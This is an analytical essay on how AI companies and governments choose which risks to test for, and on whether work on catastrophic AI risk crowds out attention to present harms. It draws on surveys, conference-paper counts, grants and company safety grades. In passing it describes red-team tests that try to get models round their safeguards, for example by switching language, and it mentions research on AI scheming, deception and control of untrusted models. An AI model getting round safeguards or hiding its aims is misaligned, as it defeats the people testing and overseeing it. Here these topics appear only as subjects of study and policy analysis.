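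In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), who include organisers of the Singapore challenge, argue that companies' in-house tests favour the developers' own categories of harm over those that users might describe. They describe a test in autumn 2024 that any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 people enrolled. But a government programme had already chosen the three scenarios, one of which was to make a film and television assistant reveal spoilers, so open recruitment wasn't enough to give participants a say in which risks were tested.

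### Joint tests by government institutes

Government AI safety institutes and other government offices from Asia, Australia, Europe, Kenya and Canada have also jointly tested two models in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker in other languages, including some widely spoken ones, than in English. The size of the differences is uncertain because the institutes ran the test only once for most languages and had few people to check the answers. The models also date from 2024.

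The institutes mostly translated existing English tests. Vij and colleagues concluded that literal translation wasn't enough and that testers should adapt each prompt to the local culture. But even a well-adapted prompt about tax evasion only helps if people in that country are worried about tax evasion.

Kenya had more influence in a later exercise on AI agents, in July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which brought local concerns into the test. However, other institutes set the categories of harm and the scoring method, and there is no record of Kenya running the models. Canada doesn't appear to have run models in any of the joint exercises either, so national wealth can't be the whole explanation. Adan and colleagues couldn't tell whether either country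 had wanted a larger role.

Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that African teams were highly independent in only two, one in Uganda and one in South Africa. Both teams designed their own tests and controlled the computing and data they needed. The South African team did this without outside funding, using its university's hardware and some rented computing. Teams that designed their tests but relied on other organisations to run them were at most partly independent. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definition of independence.

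### Whom the companies consult

When choosing risks for its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI may consult the academics, independent experts, industry bodies and US officials named in its Preparedness Framework, as well as the European Commission and other government agencies. It says separately that it may ask outside experts and "other stakeholders" to help assess risks and safeguards. "Other stakeholders" could include affected communities, but OpenAI doesn't mention them or promise to consult them.

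Governments can speak for their citizens to some extent, and consulting them is more practical than consulting hundreds of millions of users. But OpenAI names only the United States and the European Union, though most ChatGPT users live outside the United States and many live outside both. OpenAI also accepts incident reports from users and the press. This lets people complain only after they have been harmed, and it doesn't give them a role in choosing which risks OpenAI tests for.

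Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives affected communities a formal role in choosing risks, and the Seoul commitments don't require one.

### Which risks different publics fear most

If companies asked the public, they would hear about some catastrophic risks as well as present harms. In a 2026 poll by the research firm Public First, people in several countries most often mentioned job losses, loss of human control over advanced AI, and misuse by bad actors, according to GZERO Media. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, reports that cybersecurity was the leading concern worldwide in a 2023 study by Gillespie and colleagues.

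People in other surveys put everyday concerns first. The Decoder reported that in a survey by Anthropic, 64% of Americans worried about job losses, 56% about losing the ability to think for themselves and 52% about misinformation. The Star (2026), a Kenyan newspaper, reported that in another survey, 16.3% of people worried about a decline in critical thinking, 13.6% about misinformation and 13.1% about surveillance.

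Experts don't agree with one another either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three risks out of 24 that concerned them most over the next five years. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% of them chose, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Even the top risk was far from a consensus, given that random choices would have given each risk 12.5%. Only 3% of the researchers in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, compared with 11% who were most worried about malicious use.

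The percentages aren't comparable between surveys because the Americans could name several worries, while the researchers' 3% counts only those who put the existential threat first. A risk that everyone ranked second would score 100% in the first kind of survey and 0% in the second.

Still, the surveys suggest that involving the public would add more risks to the companies' lists than it would replace. OpenAI's framework already includes cyberattacks and loss of control, but it has no categories for job losses or a decline in people's ability to think, although both rank high in at least one of these surveys.

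### Knowledge, representation and power

Most people don't know enough about biology or AI to judge whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen, and showing them the evidence could be dangerous. But they could say which outcomes they would find intolerable, and experts could then work out whether a model might cause those outcomes. Local knowledge is also a form of expertise. Complaints from Bayview-Hunters Point led OEHHA to find mistakes in its own data, and the participants in Singapore found more than 1,300 biased answers after only a short training session.

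Representation is harder to get right. The Singapore challenge had about six people per country, and they weren't a cross-section of the public. Japan's six came from universities, a national research institute, the government's AI safety institute and a deep learning association, according to the University of Tokyo (2024). Voting can also leave out risks to minorities. No country put disability or sexual orientation in its top three, even though Indonesian participants had described strong prejudice against gay people. Organisers could hold separate sessions for minority groups, or let each group add one risk regardless of the vote. The category for country-specific biases partly served this purpose by letting participants test biases that weren't on the list.

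Nobody knows who might die in a future pandemic, so those people can't be invited to a workshop. A panel might therefore favour harms its members have already experienced. A company could guard against this by letting communities add risks to its list but not remove any. It could also invite people who saw a similar disaster up close, such as nurses who worked through COVID-19. The list might become too long to manage, so new risks could start in a lower tier that required study but couldn't delay a model.

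People from poorer countries can also take part formally in consultations but have no say over priorities or money. Adan and colleagues call this the "paradox of participation", a term they take from earlier work. They recommend that each participant in a joint test get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work and have the right to publish. A company might resist giving outsiders that much control over tests of dangerous capabilities, but it would have less reason to object if the tests were for bias or fraud.

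A company could keep the final decision to itself and still publish its reasons for refusing the main proposals, as OEHHA does. Residents who wanted OEHHA to count abandoned wells now know that they need better evidence of harm, whereas someone who wants OpenAI to track a new risk has no comparable process. The timing of tests also matters, because findings made after a model's release can improve the next model but can't delay that one. The Singapore challenge tested models that were already available, and none of the five African benchmarking projects that Adan and colleagues studied documented access to a model before its release.

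## Whether work on catastrophic risk crowds out present harms

If the public could add harms to a company's list, the company might reply that its safety staff were already busy with weapons and cyberattacks. Many critics think that across the whole field, concern about a future AI catastrophe draws attention and resources away from people AI is hurting now. Philosophers call this the distraction argument.

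Critics often treat four claims as one: that catastrophic risk and present harms compete for public attention, for research effort, for money and staff, and for action by lawmakers and companies. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true while another is false. For example, voters can easily worry about both fraud and pandemics, even though a tester can run only one test at a time.

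### The distraction argument and a reply

In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. It argued that such talk encouraged investment, weakened the case for regulation and let a small group of technology executives dominate the debate. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) added that it leads the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

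El Louadi also described AI models as "narrow, statistically trained artefacts" and classed the dangers of superintelligence as speculative. Less than a year later, OpenAI's Astra showed that the description was out of date. But the claim about distraction doesn't depend on whether the catastrophic danger is real, since one real danger can draw attention away from another.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more fundamental criticism. As Silva and her co-author Serena Oduro summarise it, Gebru and Torres trace much of the AI safety movement's thinking to eugenics, and argue that fear of an apocalypse drives its members to build powerful AI first. This history is a good reason to ask who draws up the list of catastrophes. It is much weaker evidence about the catastrophes themselves, because whether a model could help someone make a pathogen doesn't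 depend on the movement's origins.

Some people in the field openly rank catastrophic risks above present harms. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said in 2023 that once humanity is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give the most careful reply to the distraction argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They break the argument into two premises. The first is that discussing existential risk, by which they mean the risk of human extinction, has four effects, and the second is that these effects distract people from present harms. They dispute each of the four effects.

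| Supposed effect of the discussion | Reply |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better |
| Executives dominate the debate and call for self-regulation | Tobacco and energy executives did the same, usually by playing risks down |
| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | Companies also react to present harms that damage their brands, as Google did when it withdrew an image tool that made biased pictures |
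| Politicians legislate for future AI | In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

Swoboda and colleagues argue that even if all four effects were real, they wouldn't necessarily distract anyone, because concern about one danger of a technology can increase concern about others. They concede that some trade-offs probably exist. For example, someone worried about bias might want a company to spend its time removing prejudice from the training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this would achieve little.

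The reply shows that critics have often asserted cause and effect without demonstrating it. Its alternative explanation is plausible but doesn't prove the critics wrong. Risto Uuk, a co-author, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk. This affiliation doesn't invalidate the reasoning, but it makes independent evidence more valuable.

### Headlines and public concern

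The best evidence on public attention comes from three online experiments that Hoes and Gilardi (2025) describe in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI threatening humanity. Others read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts differed in subject but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

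If the distraction argument were right about public attention, people who read about extinction should have become less concerned about immediate risks.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
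| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests and no real effects, three or four p-values would fall below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance.

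Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is clearly distinguishable from chance. The drop of 0.42 points in the second study is what the distraction argument predicts, but it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance and didn't recur in the larger third study. The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but participants in every group still thought immediate harms were more likely.

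Search interest in most present harms also held steady or grew after the risk of extinction from AI became a news story in spring 2023, according to an analysis that Swoboda and colleagues cite. Copyright was a possible exception.

Campaigners against catastrophic risk may benefit from talking about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found evidence that concern about AI rises when people hear about nearby harms, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health. They also argue that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced lasting public engagement.

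These findings are weak evidence about institutions. A survey respondent can rate two risks nine out of ten, but a minister with time for only one AI bill has to choose between them. Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than years of lobbying, and officials might respond to expert advice or pressure from companies even if public opinion didn't change.

### Six years of conference papers

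Research effort is easier to count. Silva and Oduro examined 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. They used language models to classify each paper by its title and abstract, counting work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems as "safety" and work on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy, as "ethics".

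| Accepted papers | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 (0.2%) | 69 (0.3%) |
| All subjects | 6,946 | 20,160 |

Safety research overtook ethics research in 2025, but ethics research didn't shrink. Its share of papers stayed at roughly 5% to 7%, and the number of ethics papers almost quadrupled. Safety's share rose by 5.9 percentage points and ethics' share by 1.4, so the share of everything else fell by 7.3 points. These figures suggest that if safety research displaced anything, it was mostly other work on machine learning.

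A count of papers can't show whether ethics would have grown faster if safety hadn't attracted so many researchers. At the machine learning and language conferences, where nearly all the safety papers appear, the share of papers on ethics fell to 4.2% in 2025, so some displacement there is quite possible.

The evidence of omission is much stronger. Of the 2,182 safety papers, only eight mentioned race in their abstracts, six of them only in passing. None named Black communities. About 11% of the safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Even among 91 safety papers on evaluating harm and trustworthiness, a topic that includes biased output, none gave race a substantial role.

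Omission and displacement call for different remedies. If safety research had taken resources from work on race, moving some of them back might help. But a larger budget for ethics would not change safety researchers' own work if they have never looked at race.

Catastrophic risk is also a rare topic in these papers. Silva and Oduro found 14 papers on scheming and deception by AI systems, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, two on methods of controlling untrusted models, and one on biological risk. Together, these 28 papers are 1.3% of the safety total. Almost three-quarters of the rest are about understanding how models work internally, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. A researcher might examine a model's internal workings out of worry about extinction, but the same work could help someone trace the cause of a biased decision.

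The study doesn't count papers that discuss race only in the main text, and its conference sample excludes preprints and companies' own reports, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears. Its definitions also place most research on social bias under ethics, so some of the separation it finds between safety and ethics results from the definitions themselves. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and rely partly on measures that don't depend on the label, such as the words used in abstracts to describe racial harms. Only 3 of 254 papers focused on race described the harm in the language of safety.

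A second AI model agreed well with the first about which papers named Black communities. It agreed less well about whether ethics or safety was a main aim of a paper, so the totals for each field are less certain than the findings on race.

### Researchers who rarely write together

The same separation appears in co-authorship. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped the co-authors of 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences and calculated that 83% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. Of all possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with the 21.5% expected if the two labels were assigned at random.

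Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that few people link the fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 53%, so most of this dependence on a few people seems to be a feature of the whole network. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both fields, so many researchers have some contact with the other side despite the divide.

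Roytburg and Miller's finding also depends on how safety research is defined. Silva and Oduro checked 1,882 papers that the pair had called safety research and classified only 27% of them that way, because they counted most work on general reliability separately. They agreed with 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers can work separately without competing, as cancer and heart researchers often do. The more likely problem is that each group overlooks what the other knows. Several papers in the ethics literature found that filters for toxic language, and some methods of training models to be harmless, worked badly for speakers of African American English. Silva and Oduro point out that these findings were published as ethics research, although safety measures caused the harm.

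### Grants and the British institute

There seems to be no published breakdown of AI funding by purpose, although competition for money should be the easiest kind to measure. Grants to American groups that work on present harms allow a partial check. In three cases, the same foundation gave a grant to the same group in both 2021 and 2023, the year extinction from AI became a prominent public concern.

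| Funder and recipient | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation to the Algorithmic Justice League | $114,000 | $443,000 |
| Ford Foundation to the Distributed AI Research Institute | $333,000 | $550,000 |
| MacArthur Foundation to AI for the People | $100,000 | $175,000 |

In November 2023, ten American foundations also announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. So funding for this work didn't collapse, and these groups got more. But three pairs of grants are a tiny sample, foundations often take months to approve a grant, and money for catastrophic risk may have grown faster still. Figures on how many staff AI companies assign to each kind of harm would be more informative, but the companies don't appear to publish them.

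Britain's AI institute is a clearer example of lost capacity. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, with plans to study AI's effects on society as well as dangerous capabilities and loss of control. On 14 February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

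For someone worried about discrimination, this was a real loss, since few other public bodies had comparable expertise and access to unreleased models. But the change separated crime from discrimination more than it separated present harms from future ones. The new remit included fraud and child sexual abuse, and the institute created a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

Fear of extinction also seems unlikely to have caused the change. The government presented the new name as part of a plan for national security and economic growth. Three days earlier, the American vice president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. Work on bias was out of favour in Washington, and an interviewee at an AI company told Reuel and colleagues that the political climate was a reason for playing it down. A government could have narrowed the institute's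 work for such reasons even if nobody had worried about extinction.

### Two legal meanings of safety

Policymakers have used "safety" to mean quite different things. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. The Blueprint treated discrimination as a safety problem and called for independent audits. SB 1047 dealt mainly with mass casualties and very large financial losses, so a model could be safe under either document and unsafe under the other.

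At the British summit on AI safety in November 2023, three of the four discussions on risk were about catastrophes. Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, objected to that emphasis in a speech. She asked whether it is not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes. Wang quotes the speech and interprets her question as "safety for whom?"

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that same week, covered biological weapons as well as fraud, bias and lost jobs. This is good evidence that a government can deal with both kinds of harm in one document. An international summit has more reason to specialise, because a pandemic crosses borders and the harm from a biased hiring tool usually doesn't.

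The strongest legal evidence for the distraction argument is that the EU's code of practice made assessing discrimination risks optional while keeping assessment compulsory for four risks that can lead to catastrophes. The change came two months after Swoboda and colleagues published their reply, so their optimistic survey of legislation doesn't include it. But discrimination may have lost priority more because of corporate pressure, which critics blamed at the time, than because of concern about catastrophic risk.

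### Grades for nine companies

If work on catastrophic risk led companies to neglect present harms, those that did well on one might do badly on the other. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index allows a rough test, because its seven reviewers graded nine companies separately on each.

| Company | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | B− | D+ |
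| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | C− | D− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | C− | F |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The index converts letters to numbers on the American scale, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. A B− is worth 2.7, for example, and a D+ 1.3. The correlation between two sets of grades, x and y, is:

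r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the average grades. The result runs from −1, if one grade always falls as the other rises, to 1, if they rise together in a straight line. For current harms and existential safety:

r = 3.51 ÷ √(7.36 × 2.94) ≈ 0.75

The grades therefore tend to rise together. The same calculation gives about 0.70 for current harms and safety frameworks. The three companies with the best grades for existential safety are also the top three for current harms. If the grades were unrelated, there would be a 1 in 84 chance of this.

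The estimate is very imprecise because it is based on only nine companies. A standard 95% interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and even that assumes a smoother spread of grades than the index has, since six companies got an F for existential safety. The same reviewers also graded both subjects, so a good general impression of Anthropic could have raised both of its grades.

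Missing information could have had a similar effect. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey, and a company that discloses little may get low marks for everything. But the correlation among the five companies that answered is about 0.80, so missing answers don't explain the whole pattern.

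Company size is a more serious problem. Suppose a large company has 100 safety staff and a small one has 10, and each assigns half to catastrophic risk and half to present harms. The large company will probably get better grades for both. Yet in either company, moving one person to catastrophic risk leaves one fewer for present harms. The two grades can therefore be positively correlated across companies even if every company faces a trade-off. Following the same companies' staffing over several years would give better evidence.

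Z.ai and Alibaba are exceptions. Neither has a published safety framework, but both did better than Meta on current harms. The Future of Life Institute says the two companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. If so, the law can make a company deal with some present harms even if it has no framework.

A grade for current harms is also an average of nine indicators and doesn't show who gets hurt. Anthropic got the highest grade, but the reviewers criticised its military work, including a reported link to a strike that killed many civilians at a school in Minab, Iran.

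Catastrophic risk hasn't clearly taken priority inside the companies either. The reviewers gave no company better than a D+ for existential safety, and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. If the companies had neglected present harms to prevent catastrophes, one would expect their work on catastrophic risk to be stronger. Pressure to release products quickly is a more likely threat to both kinds of safety work, as Roytburg and Miller suggest when they argue that markets reward capability more than restraint.

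### Catastrophes that build up from smaller harms

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh disputes the distraction argument's assumption that present harms and catastrophes are separate problems. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one, in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms gradually weaken a society until a shock it could once have survived brings it down.

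Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) made a related argument in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, before ChatGPT existed. They borrow the idea of a risk factor, something that may not destroy humanity itself but makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to deal with. A war between great powers is the usual example. They argue that existing AI could be a risk factor by changing who holds power and corrupting the information people rely on. For instance, governments competing to lead in AI might neglect safety precautions, and companies richer than many countries might resist regulation.

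Present harms could raise catastrophic risk. Suppose the chance of a dangerous pandemic is 1% a year, and a healthy society has a 10% chance of failing to contain one. The yearly risk of an uncontained pandemic is then 0.1%. If years of AI-written falsehoods made people distrust health officials, and the chance of failure rose to 20%, the risk would double to 0.2%, even though nobody had made a new pathogen. CalEnviroScreen combines burdens in a similar way, multiplying a community's pollution score by a score for its residents' vulnerability.

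Most of the companies' thresholds would miss a gradual loss of trust that led to disaster. Such a loss would not meet OpenAI's test for sudden or irremediable harm, or California's single-incident rule, until it was too late to act. Anthropic's reference to destabilised global systems could cover it, but none of the company's four capability thresholds measures it.

The accumulative argument, however, gives a company reason to care about a present harm only to the extent that the harm could contribute to a catastrophe. Widespread misinformation might qualify, but faulty software wrongly refusing a man a disability benefit probably would not. His claim to protection shouldn't depend on whether his loss contributes to a catastrophe. The causal chains from present harms to catastrophe are also long, so a company could dismiss them as speculation or stretch them to include almost any harm.

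Where a harm occurs can also affect whether people see it as a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a 2024 article on global AI governance, questions whether either side of the usual debate describes harm in the global South well. The article mentions the misinformation campaigns that Kenya suffered before large language models existed, and predicts that AI's disruption of people's emotions will matter much more in poorer countries. False messages that Britain could withstand might contribute to political violence in a country with weaker institutions.

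### Safeguards that serve both aims

Some safeguards reduce both kinds of harm, so a company doesn't have to settle the philosophical argument before adopting them.

| Safeguard | Catastrophic risk | Present harm |
|---|---|---|
| Testing safeguards in many languages | Prevents someone from getting help with a weapon by switching language | Protects people who don't use English from dangerous answers |
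| Tools for examining how a model works inside | Could reveal hidden aims | Could reveal the source of a biased decision |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff can report a concealed dangerous capability | Staff can report a concealed failure with vulnerable users |
| A safety body that executives can't overrule | Can stop the release of a dangerous model | Can stop a release that fails a test for bias or suicide risk |
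| Help with software updates for poorly defended hospitals | Limits the damage from a major cyberattack | Reduces ordinary ransomware attacks |

The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its safety advisers, and found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of its executives. More independent oversight would help with present harms only if the overseers' remit included them. A committee that considered only weapons and cyberattacks would not help people harmed in other ways.

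Roytburg and Miller propose tests that combine the two fields' methods. A model might have to resist people trying to get round its safeguards while also treating different groups fairly. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests. It also wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests in standard English and 4% in African American English. If a tenth of the harmless requests are in African American English, the average error is:

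0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 4% = 1.3%

A company that looked only at the average would probably be satisfied with the filter. The filter would fail a joint test with a limit of 2% for every group, and engineers might fix the problem by giving it better examples of the dialect. That would take some time, but it wouldn't make anyone less safe.

### Where companies still have to choose

Sometimes better examples won't be enough. If the only way to bring the error down to 2% were to make the filter less strict, it might then catch 97% of dangerous requests instead of 99%, which would triple the number that got through. For insults, that could be acceptable in order to treat speakers of the dialect fairly. For instructions on making a pathogen, most people would want the stricter filter, but the company would then owe the people it wrongly blocked a quick way to appeal.

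Preventing catastrophes can also conflict with privacy. To catch someone planning an attack, a company may need to monitor conversations, including those of people who confide in a chatbot because they have nobody else. Surveillance is also one of the risk factors that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe, so a safeguard against one catastrophe could slightly increase the risk of another. Monitoring only for a few very dangerous subjects, and quickly deleting all other conversations, would reduce the conflict but not remove it.

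The hardest choice is how to use scarce staff. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) answers the *Nature* editorial with the risk-management rule that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

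Price acknowledges the objection that a sufficiently terrible story, however improbable, could justify stopping almost anything. He replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. In one survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction.

The rule is a strong argument against ignoring catastrophic risk, but it doesn't say how many people should work on it. That depends on how much an extra person would achieve. In an invented example, a company can assign one more tester either to biological weapons or to dangerous medical advice:

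- Biological weapons: a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of 10 million deaths, which the tester could reduce by 1%. Expected lives saved = 10,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 10 a year.
- Medical advice: 400 deaths a year, which the tester could reduce by 5%. Expected lives saved = 400 × 0.05 = 20 a year.

On these figures, the tester should work on medical advice. If the chance of an attack were 1 in 1,000, the biological work would save 100 lives a year, and the tester should do that instead. Nobody can estimate that chance reliably enough to be confident of either result. The calculation also counts every life equally but leaves out who the victims are, which matters for both catastrophes and present harms.

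The tenth person to work on a problem usually achieves less than the first, so a company with 50 people testing for biological weapons and nobody testing medical advice could probably save more lives by moving one or two of them. Price favours dealing with both kinds of risk together, partly to avoid inefficient specialisation. A company unsure how likely each kind of harm is could reserve a minimum share of its testing time for each and publish the split. Critics could then dispute the figures, and the company would have to explain any share that fell to zero.
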